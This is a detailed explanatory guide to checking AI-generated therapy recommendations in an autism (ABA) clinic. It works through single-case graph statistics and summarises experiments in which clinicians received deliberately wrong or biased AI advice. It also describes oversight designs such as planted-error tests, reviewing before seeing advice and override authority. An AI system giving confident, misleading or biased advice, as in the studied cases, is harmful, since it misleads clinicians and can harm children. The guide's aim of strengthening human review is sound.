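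### Reading the graph

The analyst plots the scores in order and draws a vertical line where the reward changed. The sessions before the line are the baseline. Judging the graph by eye is called visual inspection, and *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs* (Lanovaz and Hranchuk, 2021) lists five features it covers: level, trend, variability, overlap and the speed of the change.

The level, or average score in each phase, rose from 2.8 with juice to 5.25 with bubbles. The trend, or slope, shows that the boy's scores were already rising by about 0.2 a session with juice, so he might have improved a little anyway. Variability is how widely the scores scatter, which was from 2 to 4 with juice and from 3 to 7 with bubbles. Two of the eight bubble scores overlap with the juice scores, meaning they are no higher than his best juice score. The change was also fairly slow, since he dropped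 back to 3 in the third bubble session and didn't stay above his best juice score until the fourth.

How much a slow start matters depends on the programme. A reward the boy likes should work almost at once, so a change that appears only after several weeks would suggest another cause. Head-banging can increase at first under a sound plan, so a recommender that proposes dropping the plan after three bad sessions could be wrong.

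### Checks that come before the graph

If the technician's marks are wrong, the graph will be wrong too. To check them, a second observer marks some of the same sessions without seeing the technician's marks. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Challenges of Community Rehabilitation Service Programs for Children* (2024) cites a convention from the methodologist Alan Kazdin that agreement between observers is good at 80% to 100% and should not fall below 75%.

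The clinic should compare the two sets of marks try by try. Suppose that, out of ten tries, the technician marks tries 1 to 6 as correct and the observer marks tries 3 to 8. Both count six correct tries, but they disagree on four of the ten.

Two recent studies of young children's communication and play give examples of a reasonable check. In *The Effects of Video Visual Scene Displays on the Symbolic Communication* (2026), the second coder first had to reach 80% agreement on three practice videos in a row. She then coded a random 20% of the sessions in each phase without knowing which phase she was watching. *Secondary Analysis of a Brief Parent-Implemented NDBI on Activity-Engaged Triadic Interactions* (2026) reports checks on at least 30% of both phases, with average agreement of 94% to 95%. Checking both phases is important because a technician who likes the bubbles idea may start counting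 doubtful tries as correct, which would raise the boy's scores just when the reward changed.

Next the analyst checks whether technicians delivered the programme as written. An observer can tick off four steps on each try: the picture is within reach, the technician waits five seconds, any prompt is at the planned level, and bubbles come only after a correct try. Staff who get 36 of 40 steps right score 90%, but if all four mistakes were blowing bubbles when the boy fussed, he may be learning to fuss. When delivery was poor, the analyst should retrain the staff and collect new data before considering changes to the programme.

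The analyst also has to ask the family and staff what else changed around the sixth session, and write the dates on the graph. The boy may have recovered from an ear infection, started a new medicine, begun to sleep better or moved to a technician he prefers. Any of these could raise his scores with juice as well.

### The conservative dual-criteria method, worked by hand

Two analysts who have made all these checks can still disagree about whether the boy's scores really changed. Fisher, Kelley and Lomas (2003), in *Visual aids and structured criteria for improving visual inspection and interpretation*, introduced the conservative dual-criteria method to make such judgements more accurate. Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010), in *Conservative Dual-Criterion Method for Single-Case Research*, turned it into a guide that anyone with a spreadsheet can follow. For the boy's data, the steps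 are:

1. Draw the baseline mean. The five juice scores add up to 14, so the mean is 2.8. Extend it as a flat line across the bubble sessions.
2. Draw the baseline trend. The straight line that best fits the juice scores has a height of 2.8 + 0.2(*t* − 3) at session *t*. Extend this line as well.
3. Shift both lines by 0.25 standard deviations in the direction the analyst hopes for. The standard deviation of the juice scores, a measure of their scatter, is 0.84, so both lines move up by 0.21. For a programme meant to reduce head-banging, they would move down.
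4. Count the treatment scores that lie beyond both lines.
5. Compare the count with the published cut-off. For eight treatment scores, it is seven.

| Session | Correct tries | Shifted mean line | Shifted trend line | Above both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.01 | 3.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 3.01 | 3.81 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 3.01 | 4.01 | No |
| 9 | 6 | 3.01 | 4.21 | Yes |
| 10 | 6 | 3.01 | 4.41 | Yes |
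| 11 | 5 | 3.01 | 4.61 | Yes |
| 12 | 7 | 3.01 | 4.81 | Yes |
| 13 | 6 | 3.01 | 5.01 | Yes |

Seven of the eight scores are above both lines, so the boy's performance passes the test. It would have failed if the same five juice scores had come in the order 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The mean would still be 2.8, but the boy would already have been improving before the bubble sessions began. The trend line would rise by 0.4 a session, and only four of the bubble scores would be above it.

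The cut-off of seven is based on the probabilities of tossing a coin eight times. If the bubbles did nothing and each score were equally likely to land on either side of the lines, eight sessions would have 256 equally likely patterns. One pattern has all eight scores above the lines and eight have exactly seven, so the probability of passing by chance would be 9/256, or about 3.5%. With a cut-off of six, it would be 37/256, or about 14%.

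### What can go wrong with the count

Real sessions are not separate coin tosses. A boy with a cold does badly on Monday and probably on Tuesday too, so neighbouring scores resemble each other. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and it makes long runs on one side of the lines more likely. In a simplified model, let *s* be the chance that a session falls on the same side as the one before. The chance of a false pass is then

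½*s*⁷ + *s*⁶(1 − *s*) + 3*s*⁵(1 − *s*)².

The three terms cover all eight scores above the lines, one miss at the first or last score, and one miss in between. When *s* is ½, the formula gives 9/256 again. Lanovaz and Hranchuk took an average autocorrelation of 0.2 from an earlier survey of published graphs. That value makes *s* about 0.56 and raises the chance of a false pass to between 5% and 6%. Barnard-Brak, Watkins and Richman, in *Autocorrelation and estimates of treatment effect size for single-case experimental design data*, found a higher average of 0.46 across 304 data series. That would make *s* about 0.65 and the chance of a false pass about 9%.

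Fisher and colleagues shifted the lines to offset this problem, according to Lanovaz, Giannakakos and Destras (2020), in *Machine Learning to Analyze Single-Case Data*. The shift may be enough when autocorrelation is mild. Swoboda and colleagues add that the coin-toss calculation is also wrong because each score has to beat two lines. This makes a false pass less likely, so the 3.5% is only a rough guide.

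The choice of trend line can also decide the result. R Documentation's *Conservative Dual-Criterion Method* describes a free function that does the whole calculation and offers three ways to fit the line. If the analyst draws the boy's baseline trend through the average of the first two juice sessions and the average of the last two, it rises by a third of a try per session. Only four of the bubble scores are above this line, and the boy's data fail the test. Five baseline scores are too few to estimate a slope reliably. A clinic should choose one way of fitting the line before it looks at anyone's data, and should treat a result that depends on this choice as doubtful.

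Repeated checking is a particular risk with software that updates after every session. The cut-offs are five out of five sessions, six out of six, six out of seven and seven out of eight. An analyst who checks at each of these points and stops at the first pass has a 9/128 chance of a false positive, double the original figure, even if the scores are independent. Lanovaz and Hranchuk warn that repeated use of their own models may cause the same problem.

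A failed count is weak evidence that a programme doesn't work. In *How Many Tiers Do We Need?*, Lanovaz and Turgeon (2020) tested the unshifted version of the method on simulated data. The method detected a real change 80% of the time and raised a false alarm about 8% of the time. If a recommender proposes abandoning a plan because it has had "no effect", the plan may still be working, since the method missed one real effect in five in these simulations.

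Swoboda and colleagues stress that a pass doesn't prove the bubbles caused the improvement either. A new medicine that the boy started on the same day could have produced the same count. The analyst could go back to juice for a few sessions to see whether his scores fall. That would be harmless here, but indefensible if the plan had stopped him banging his head.

The analyst could also test this by following the recommender's suggestion to introduce bubbles in the client's other programmes, starting them in one programme at a time, a week or two apart. A new medicine would probably improve all the programmes together, whereas bubbles should improve each one only after they are introduced there. In Lanovaz and Turgeon's simulations, requiring a clear change in at least two of three such comparisons cut false alarms to under 2% and still detected 89% of real effects. Requiring a change in all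 three detected only 54%.

### How well behaviour analysts read graphs

Expert behaviour analysts often disagree about whether a graph shows a change, so a calculation shouldn't be judged only by how closely it matches one analyst's reading. Lanovaz and Hranchuk asked five behaviour analysts with doctoral-level certification, all of whom taught the subject, whether each of 1,024 graphs showed a clear increase. The graphs were simulated, so the researchers knew which ones contained a real change. On average, two experts agreed on 75% of the graphs, with individual pairs ranging from 59% to 86%.

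| | Share of graphs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Five experts | 63% to 74% |
| Conservative dual-criteria method | 73% |
| First machine-learning model | 77% |
| Second machine-learning model | 81% |

Answering "change" for every graph would have been right 62.5% of the time, because 640 of the graphs contained a real change, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The experts also made different mistakes. One saw a change in more than 40% of the graphs that had none, while the expert with the fewest false alarms missed the most real changes. The machine-learning models balanced the two errors better, but Lanovaz and Hranchuk had trained them on 96,000 graphs from the same simulation, an advantage they might not have with real clients.

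A baseline trend led every expert and every method to raise more false alarms. Half of the graphs looked more variable only because their vertical axis had a different scale. This did not affect the calculations, but three of the five experts raised more false alarms on those graphs. A recommender that zooms in on a small rise could therefore convince an analyst that something has changed, so a clinic should fix the scale of its graphs in advance.

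Experts do better on real data than on simulated data. In *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods* (Taylor and Lanovaz, 2022), five raters with doctorates judged 198 graphs from an Australian feeding programme. They agreed with each other and with the dual-criteria method 84% of the time, and with the better machine-learning model 85% of the time. The real changes may have been larger than the simulated ones, and some graphs were two flat lines at the same height.

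All 198 graphs came from six children, which limited their variety. Agreement was also lower when the calculations found an effect (78% to 79%) than when they found none (87%), which matters because a suggestion to extend a programme usually rests on an apparent effect. The raters didn't know which behaviour was graphed or what treatment the child was getting, whereas a child's own analyst would know both and might judge better or might see the improvement she was hoping for. Nobody could check which readings were right, because the true effect of a treatment isn't known for real graphs.

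General-purpose language models can now read these graphs too. *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs*, a conference study from April 2026, tested Claude on 80 simulated graphs. Claude was at least 85% accurate at identifying phase lengths, trends and true effects. It found 93% of the real changes but also reported a change in 33% of the graphs that had none, and it did worse when the data contained a trend or varied widely. If a clinic made 100 programme changes and half had no effect, Claude would, at those rates, report that 63 had worked, and about 16 of those reports would be false. Newer models may do better, but for now a spreadsheet that counts points is a safer second opinion than a chatbot's reading of the graph.

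Simple aids can improve the analysts' own readings. Lanovaz and colleagues recount an experiment in which training in the dual-criteria method raised agreement among novices from 71% to 95%. In a master's thesis, *Assessing Visual Analysis Skills with Board Certified Behavior Analysts*, Fronte (2026) tested a flowchart for deciding whether to complete, continue, modify or discontinue a treatment. Only four of the 16 behaviour analysts reached the required standard without it, and the other 12 all made more correct decisions once they had it. The study was small and measured decisions about graphs rather than clients' progress, but a flowchart is easy to try.

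### What a second method adds to review

A second reading of the same data is useful when it catches a mistake the analyst would otherwise make. Lanovaz and Hranchuk's results can be used to estimate how often that happens. Each graph had only two possible answers, so whenever an expert and the dual-criteria method disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The expert with the most false alarms was wrong on 26% of the graphs, and the method was right on about half of those. Another expert was wrong on 30%, but agreed with the method so often that the method was right on only about a fifth of those. The better machine-learning model was right on about half of the second expert's mistakes.

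A method helps an analyst least when it makes the same mistakes she does. Running the dual-criteria method also adds little if the recommender already uses it, because it will give the same answer. Every method relies on the technician's marks, so none can correct a false record. A separate check of the session video may be more useful than a third calculation.

The analyst should judge the graph and run the count before she opens the recommendation, partly to limit automation bias. If her reading, the count and the recommendation all agree, she can move on to whether the change suits the child. If they disagree, she might collect three more sessions, check the delivery again or ask a colleague. It is reasonable to wait for more data when choosing between bubbles and juice, but if a child is hurting himself, she has to act on what she knows and watch him closely.

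A colleague can judge the graphs more independently if she doesn't know what the analyst expects. *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs* (2022) describes masked visual analysis, in which raters who don't know when a treatment began try to work it out from the graphs. If the boy's analyst introduced bubbles into four programmes in a random order, a colleague who guessed would get the order right one time in 24. If she gets it right from the graphs alone, the bubbles very probably made a visible difference.

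### What no graph can show

The boy's graph records how often he asks for bubbles in ten arranged tries with a technician. It doesn't show whether he asks for anything at home, where he still pulls adults to the fridge by the sleeve, or what he missed while he was practising this programme. It also doesn't show how he feels about the sessions, unless somebody measured that. A boy who stops pushing the cards away may have started to enjoy the sessions, or he may have learned that nobody stops when he protests.

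A graph also cannot show whether a goal was worth choosing. Suppose a recommender suggests a programme to stop an autistic girl flapping her hands. The technicians deliver it perfectly, two observers agree on every mark, and the flapping falls until all eight treatment points lie below both lines. If the flapping hurt nobody and helped her to stay calm, the recommendation was still wrong. To find out whether it did, the analyst has to watch her when she flaps, and ask both her, in whatever way she can answer, and the people who know her best.

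## Arranging review so that clinicians catch wrong recommendations

An analyst who plots the boy's scores, counts the points and asks his mother about ear infections will catch many wrong recommendations. If she instead approved the changes with a click, the clinic's records might look the same. Several research teams have tested how clinicians treat advice in practice by deliberately giving them wrong recommendations.

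### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American prescribers, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each prescriber saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had chosen but presented as a machine-learning model's. Eight recommendations were for a drug that a panel of five experts considered a best choice, and four were for one the panel considered poor. Prescribers scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

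In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Three cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three from a model that the researchers had biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

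The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

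| Experiment and measure | No advice | Sound advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues: score for choice of drug | 0.357 | 0.384 | 0.299 |
| Jabbour and colleagues: diagnostic accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, inexperienced readers | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, very experienced readers | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
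| ChatGPT-4o trial: diagnostic reasoning score | – | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the advice was wrong) |

Wrong advice hurt performance in all four experiments, though by very different amounts. In the ChatGPT-4o trial, the loss averaged 14 points across six cases after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations did no harm, physicians lost about 28 points on each case with a flawed one. This happened even though using the software was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of them consulted it.

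These results are fairly typical. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies. Clinicians can also accept wrong advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

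Some of the evidence is more encouraging. The same paper cites a study by Küper and colleagues (2025), in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment and followed right advice more than wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by other physicians. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's output, but doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

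Between 30% and 50% of the advice in the four experiments in the table was wrong, compared with 6% in the imaginary clinic. An analyst who has seen hundreds of good recommendations has more reason to trust the next one than a physician who has just read two bad ones. But she may take more care than a volunteer in an experiment, because her decision affects a real child. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to ABA, where the reviewer also knows her client and a programme change often has no single right answer. The antidepressant study is the closest match, because its prescribers were choosing between several reasonable treatments.

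### When patients' results contradict the software

Unlike most of those physicians, behaviour analysts have a steady supply of data on how each client responds, which should in principle expose bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from such data.

In one experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after making their decision.

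The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

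Part of the problem is that a physician who treats nearly everyone in a group sees many recoveries and has few untreated patients to compare them with. The same could happen in ABA. Suppose a recommender classes a girl as a slow learner and suggests 20 sessions on every teaching step. She will then spend 20 sessions on each step, and her graph will seem to confirm the label. Her analyst can find out whether the label is right only by letting her move faster in at least one programme.

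Vinas and colleagues accept that their task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, so deferring to the label was partly reasonable. Still, the experiments suggest that reviewers may miss a bad recommendation even when the evidence against it is on their screens.

### Explanations and citations

In these experiments, explanations of the software's recommendations gave little protection when the advice was wrong, although the FDA's exemption for decision support depends on letting clinicians see the basis for a recommendation.

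In some of the antidepressant cases, Jacobs and colleagues explained the advice by listing four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. Prescribers scored 0.357 with no advice, 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong advice and this explanation. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but the explanation did not improve prescribers' scores when the advice was wrong.

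Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians a heatmap showing which part of the chest X-ray the model had used. When the model was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in old people, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia and should have alerted clinicians to the bias. Clinicians with heatmaps did only 2.3 points better on biased predictions than those without, and the true effect could plausibly have been zero. To catch a wrong prediction this way, a clinician has to understand what the heatmap means and why the highlighted area is irrelevant.

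Explanations may not add much to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw an explanation.

Links to sources seem more useful, because clinicians can read and judge the sources themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer, rated whether each passage supported it and decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to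 wrong ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. The physician kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the passages supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support for a wrong answer, though no passage could really have supported one.

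With so few cases, the size of this effect is uncertain. The physicians' own doubts may also explain some of it, since someone who is unsure of her answer may be readier both to see support in a passage and to switch. Even so, the same mistake could happen in the juice programme. The software might suggest two pictures and link to a session in which the boy got nine out of ten. The link goes to the right session, but the technician left the prompt column blank, so the record doesn't show whether the boy was prompted.

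A better display would flag gaps like this beside the recommendation. It could also replace the usual "I have reviewed the data" tick box with a question the analyst can't answer without looking at the data, such as which adults got these scores and what help they gave.

### When clinicians make good advice worse

Review can also fail when clinicians reject advice they should have followed. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

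Later trials found that clinicians did benefit from the software, but not that they outperformed it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with an AI system that gave either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, though neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. The physicians Chanda and colleagues tested weren't more accurate than the system they used either.

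The antidepressant study shows that prescribers with AI advice can do no better than prescribers alone. Those who saw the simulated model's advice scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it, although the model would have scored 0.667 by itself. Right advice raised their score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. Because the model gave right advice twice as often as wrong advice, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

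This result is not a reason for an ABA clinic to drop its reviewers. The researchers set the 0.667 themselves by deciding how often the model would be right, and they defined "right" as agreeing with the experts. The written cases also included all the information the software needed. In a clinic, the software may lack relevant information, such as that the boy's ear hurts or that a new technician started on Tuesday.

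A reviewer can add most by finding those missing facts. Second-guessing a calculation that the software is good at may well make the result worse. She is more likely to improve it by checking the records that went into the calculation, asking the technician what happened and watching the child.

The clinic also needs to count the right recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose an analyst catches 48 of the 60 wrong recommendations in a month but also rejects 47 (5%) of the 940 right ones. If most of the 48 suggested dull rewards and some of the 47 would have ended a failing programme, the children might have been better off without her review. But the review was worth having if it stopped a change that would have led to a head injury.

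### Writing down a judgement before seeing the recommendation

If the analyst decides what she would do before she opens the recommendation, she at least starts from the child's data. There is some evidence that this helps. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on comparing photographs of faces, cites preliminary findings that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first. In another face-matching experiment, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, deciding first made no significant difference when the advice was wrong, but the advice was wrong in only a few cases.

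Having clinicians decide before they see the system's recommendation does not fully protect against its errors. All the physicians in the dermatology study recorded an answer before they saw the system's, but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong.

A written first judgement also leaves a record. The clinic can count how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the software's recommendation, then ask a senior colleague to judge a sample of the changes. Without that record, the clinic can't tell whether an analyst who approved a recommendation agreed with it all along or abandoned a better plan.

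The note can be as short as "Stay on one picture, only Dana gets this result," which takes ten seconds to type, and the software can display it next to the recommendation. Requiring a note for every switch between two approved rewards would soon lead to copied and pasted notes, so the clinic should require one only for changes that need approval in advance.

### Showing how doubtful a recommendation is

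*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning for doubtful advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

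This is one of the few safeguards tested in a randomised trial. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light for each case was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, rather than on the model's own confidence alone. Other models may easily spot a planted medical error, but they are less likely to spot a recommendation that follows logically from a technician's false record. A green light on that recommendation could do the same damage as a misleading citation.

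A confidence figure is useful only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. In the antidepressant study, the top recommendation always had a predicted success score between 0.70 and 0.80, whether the drug was a good or poor choice. Before displaying confidence figures, a clinic should use its silent trial to check that recommendations marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

### Adding a second reviewer

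The second clinician who reviews a change to a self-injury plan should form her own judgment before seeing the software's suggestion. The mammogram results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Very experienced readers were wrong 54.5% of the time when shown a wrong suggestion. If two of them saw the same wrong suggestion and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 30% of the time (0.545²).

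Now suppose that the second reader doesn't see the suggestion and misreads 17.7% of mammograms, the rate for very experienced readers whose suggestion was right. Both readers would then misread the same mammogram only about 10% of the time (0.545 × 0.177). The real figures would probably be worse in both cases, since two people can independently misread a difficult mammogram and a reader with no suggestion may do worse than one with a correct suggestion. But the second reader adds more if she hasn't seen the software's suggestion.

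A junior analyst who sees that her supervisor has approved a plan will find it hard to object, so she should also write down her view before he gives his. If they disagree, they should settle it by discussing the child and going back to the assessment rather than by deferring to the software.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A clinic can estimate how often its analysts catch wrong recommendations by deliberately adding a few to the queue, as the researchers did, and counting how many the analysts catch. Airport security software similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

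The software must block a planted error from reaching a technician, even if an analyst approves it, and should tell the analyst immediately that it was a test. Staff should know in advance that tests happen. Good test cases would resemble the most harmful mistakes, such as a mastered target with blank prompts or a new plan for head-banging for a boy who has started touching his jaw, because obvious errors would make analysts seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

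If the clinic plants 20 errors in a month and its analysts catch 16, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. That range is too wide for comparing individual analysts, though several months of results could show whether a new display or a lighter caseload has helped. The clinic should also include some recommendations that a panel has judged to be right, so that nobody can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

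### How many hours review takes

Reviewing each of the imaginary clinic's 1,000 monthly recommendations for ten minutes would take 167 hours a month. At two minutes each, review would take 33 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes each working day.

Say that a two-minute review catches half of the 60 wrong recommendations and a ten-minute review catches 80%. Those rates are invented, but they help to show what the extra time buys. The longer reviews cost 133 more hours and catch 18 more errors, which is over seven hours per error. If the reviews catch serious errors at the same rate as minor ones, only three of the 18 would be serious. The clinic would do better to divide its time according to the possible harm:

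| Recommendations | Number | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between approved rewards | 300 | Two minutes each for one in ten, afterwards | 1 |
| Teaching steps with complete records | 480 | Two minutes each | 16 |
| Teaching steps with gaps in the records, or where the analyst disagrees | 150 | Ten minutes each | 25 |
| Changes in therapy hours | 30 | One hour each, with the family | 30 |
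| Changes to self-injury plans | 40 | 45 minutes each by two clinicians | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **132** |

The self-injury plans make up 4% of the recommendations and take 45% of the review time. The total, 132 hours, is still 35 hours less than it would take to spend ten minutes on every recommendation. If that is more time than the software saves, the clinic has a good reason not to buy it.

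If each analyst can set aside four hours a week for review, the clinic needs nine analysts to cover the 132 hours of review each month. Six analysts can provide only 96 hours, which leaves the clinic 36 short. Having the software make fewer suggestions, starting with the low-stakes ones that save the least work, is a safer way to close the gap than speeding up the reviews. A caseload limit should therefore cover recommendations as well as clients, because software can double the number of recommendations without changing the number of clients.

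Time pressure can make errors more severe even when it doesn't make them more frequent. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants showed clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this bias more frequent, but it did move people closer to the software's wrong answer. The experiment included few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed a difference in frequency.

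Analysts need enough time to review AI recommendations, even when they are held responsible for the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface, so responsibility may well make people more careful. According to the *Practice Parameters*, some states treat the healthcare provider as solely responsible for interpreting AI output correctly. An analyst in one of those states who has 50 recommendations to review before lunch would take all the blame for errors she had no realistic way to catch.

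### Signs that review has become a formality

The easiest way to spot reviewers who miss wrong recommendations is to check for an approval rate close to 100%. If the silent trial suggested that 60 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who approves 995 of 1,000 has caught five of them at most. An approval rate of 94% is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have rejected all 60 wrong recommendations or 60 good ones.

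Fast approval is another sign, because nobody can read a graph, check the prompts and think about the child in six seconds. The software's logs may also show that an analyst rarely opens the session data, or that she approves 80 recommendations in a row late on Friday afternoon.

A more revealing test is whether a clinician's decisions depend on the evidence. She should reject recommendations based on incomplete records more often than those based on complete ones. If she approves 98% of both, she probably isn't reading the records. The same is true if the first judgement she writes down always matches the software's, particularly if she enters it a second before opening the recommendation.

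However, managers can misread the logs. An analyst who watched the boy's session that morning may need only a few seconds to approve the next step, so a manager should ask her about it before drawing conclusions. If the clinic sets a minimum review time, some people will leave the screen open while they answer emails. When several analysts show the same signs, they most likely have too much to review.

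### Training reviewers and keeping their skills

All the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT-4o trial had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, but this wasn't enough to stop wrong advice from misleading them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Knowing about AI can make people too dismissive of its recommendations. In the antidepressant study, prescribers who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. The extremely familiar group also tended to be more confident and less accurate. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so ignoring nearly all of them was a poor strategy.

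Training should give analysts practice in telling good recommendations from bad ones. A clinic could build a set of cases from its own silent trial, including the software's worst mistakes and some surprising suggestions that turned out to be right. Analysts would judge each recommendation and then learn whether it was right. They rarely get such clear feedback in daily work, where a wrong approval may not become apparent for months.

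Experience helps too, as the mammogram results suggest, but routine use of software may erode the skills that come with it. The *Practice Parameters* use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work, such as remembering or deciding, to a tool. Offloading appointment reminders is harmless, but an analyst who stops reading graphs herself will gradually lose the skill that makes her review useful.

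The best-known evidence that using AI may weaken clinicians' own skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of the examinations before the change and 22% of those after it.

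The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients could have differed between the two periods, and the centres were busier after AI arrived, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. Spotting growths on a moving image is also very different from planning a child's therapy. The result gives clinics a reason to watch for lost skill among their analysts, but it doesn't prove that it will happen.

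One simple precaution is to withhold the software's suggestion in a random tenth of routine cases and have the analyst plan the next step alone. This keeps her in practice and lets the clinic compare her unaided decisions with those she makes with the software's help. New analysts should do more of their work this way, because someone who has only ever approved programmes drafted by the software has had little chance to learn what a good one looks like.

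## Giving clinicians, technicians and families the power to reject a recommendation

An analyst who spots a wrong recommendation can prevent harm only if she can *override* it, meaning reject or alter it. Software makers can provide a button for this, but the button is of little use if rejecting a recommendation takes half an hour or if her manager asks her to explain every override.

### What makes an override real

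The analyst needs the authority to reject a recommendation without asking anyone who would gain from its acceptance. A clinic's policy can state that a rejection takes effect immediately and that only another clinician who has examined the child's data may reverse it. When two clinicians review a change to a self-injury plan, either should be able to block it.

Rejecting a recommendation also has to be quick. The analyst from the imaginary clinic catches 48 wrong recommendations in a month and turns down 47 right ones. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a five-minute form, her 95 rejections take nearly eight hours, and she will soon start approving the doubtful ones. A one-minute form would cut the time to about an hour and a half.

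An analyst who rejects the software's plan also needs something to use instead. If the only alternative on the screen is an empty page, a tired analyst will accept the plan. The child's current programme should stay in place and ready to run until the analyst approves a change. That default is safe for the juice programme but may be dangerous for a boy whose current plan is failing to stop him hurting himself, so in his case a rejection has to come with a plan for the next session.

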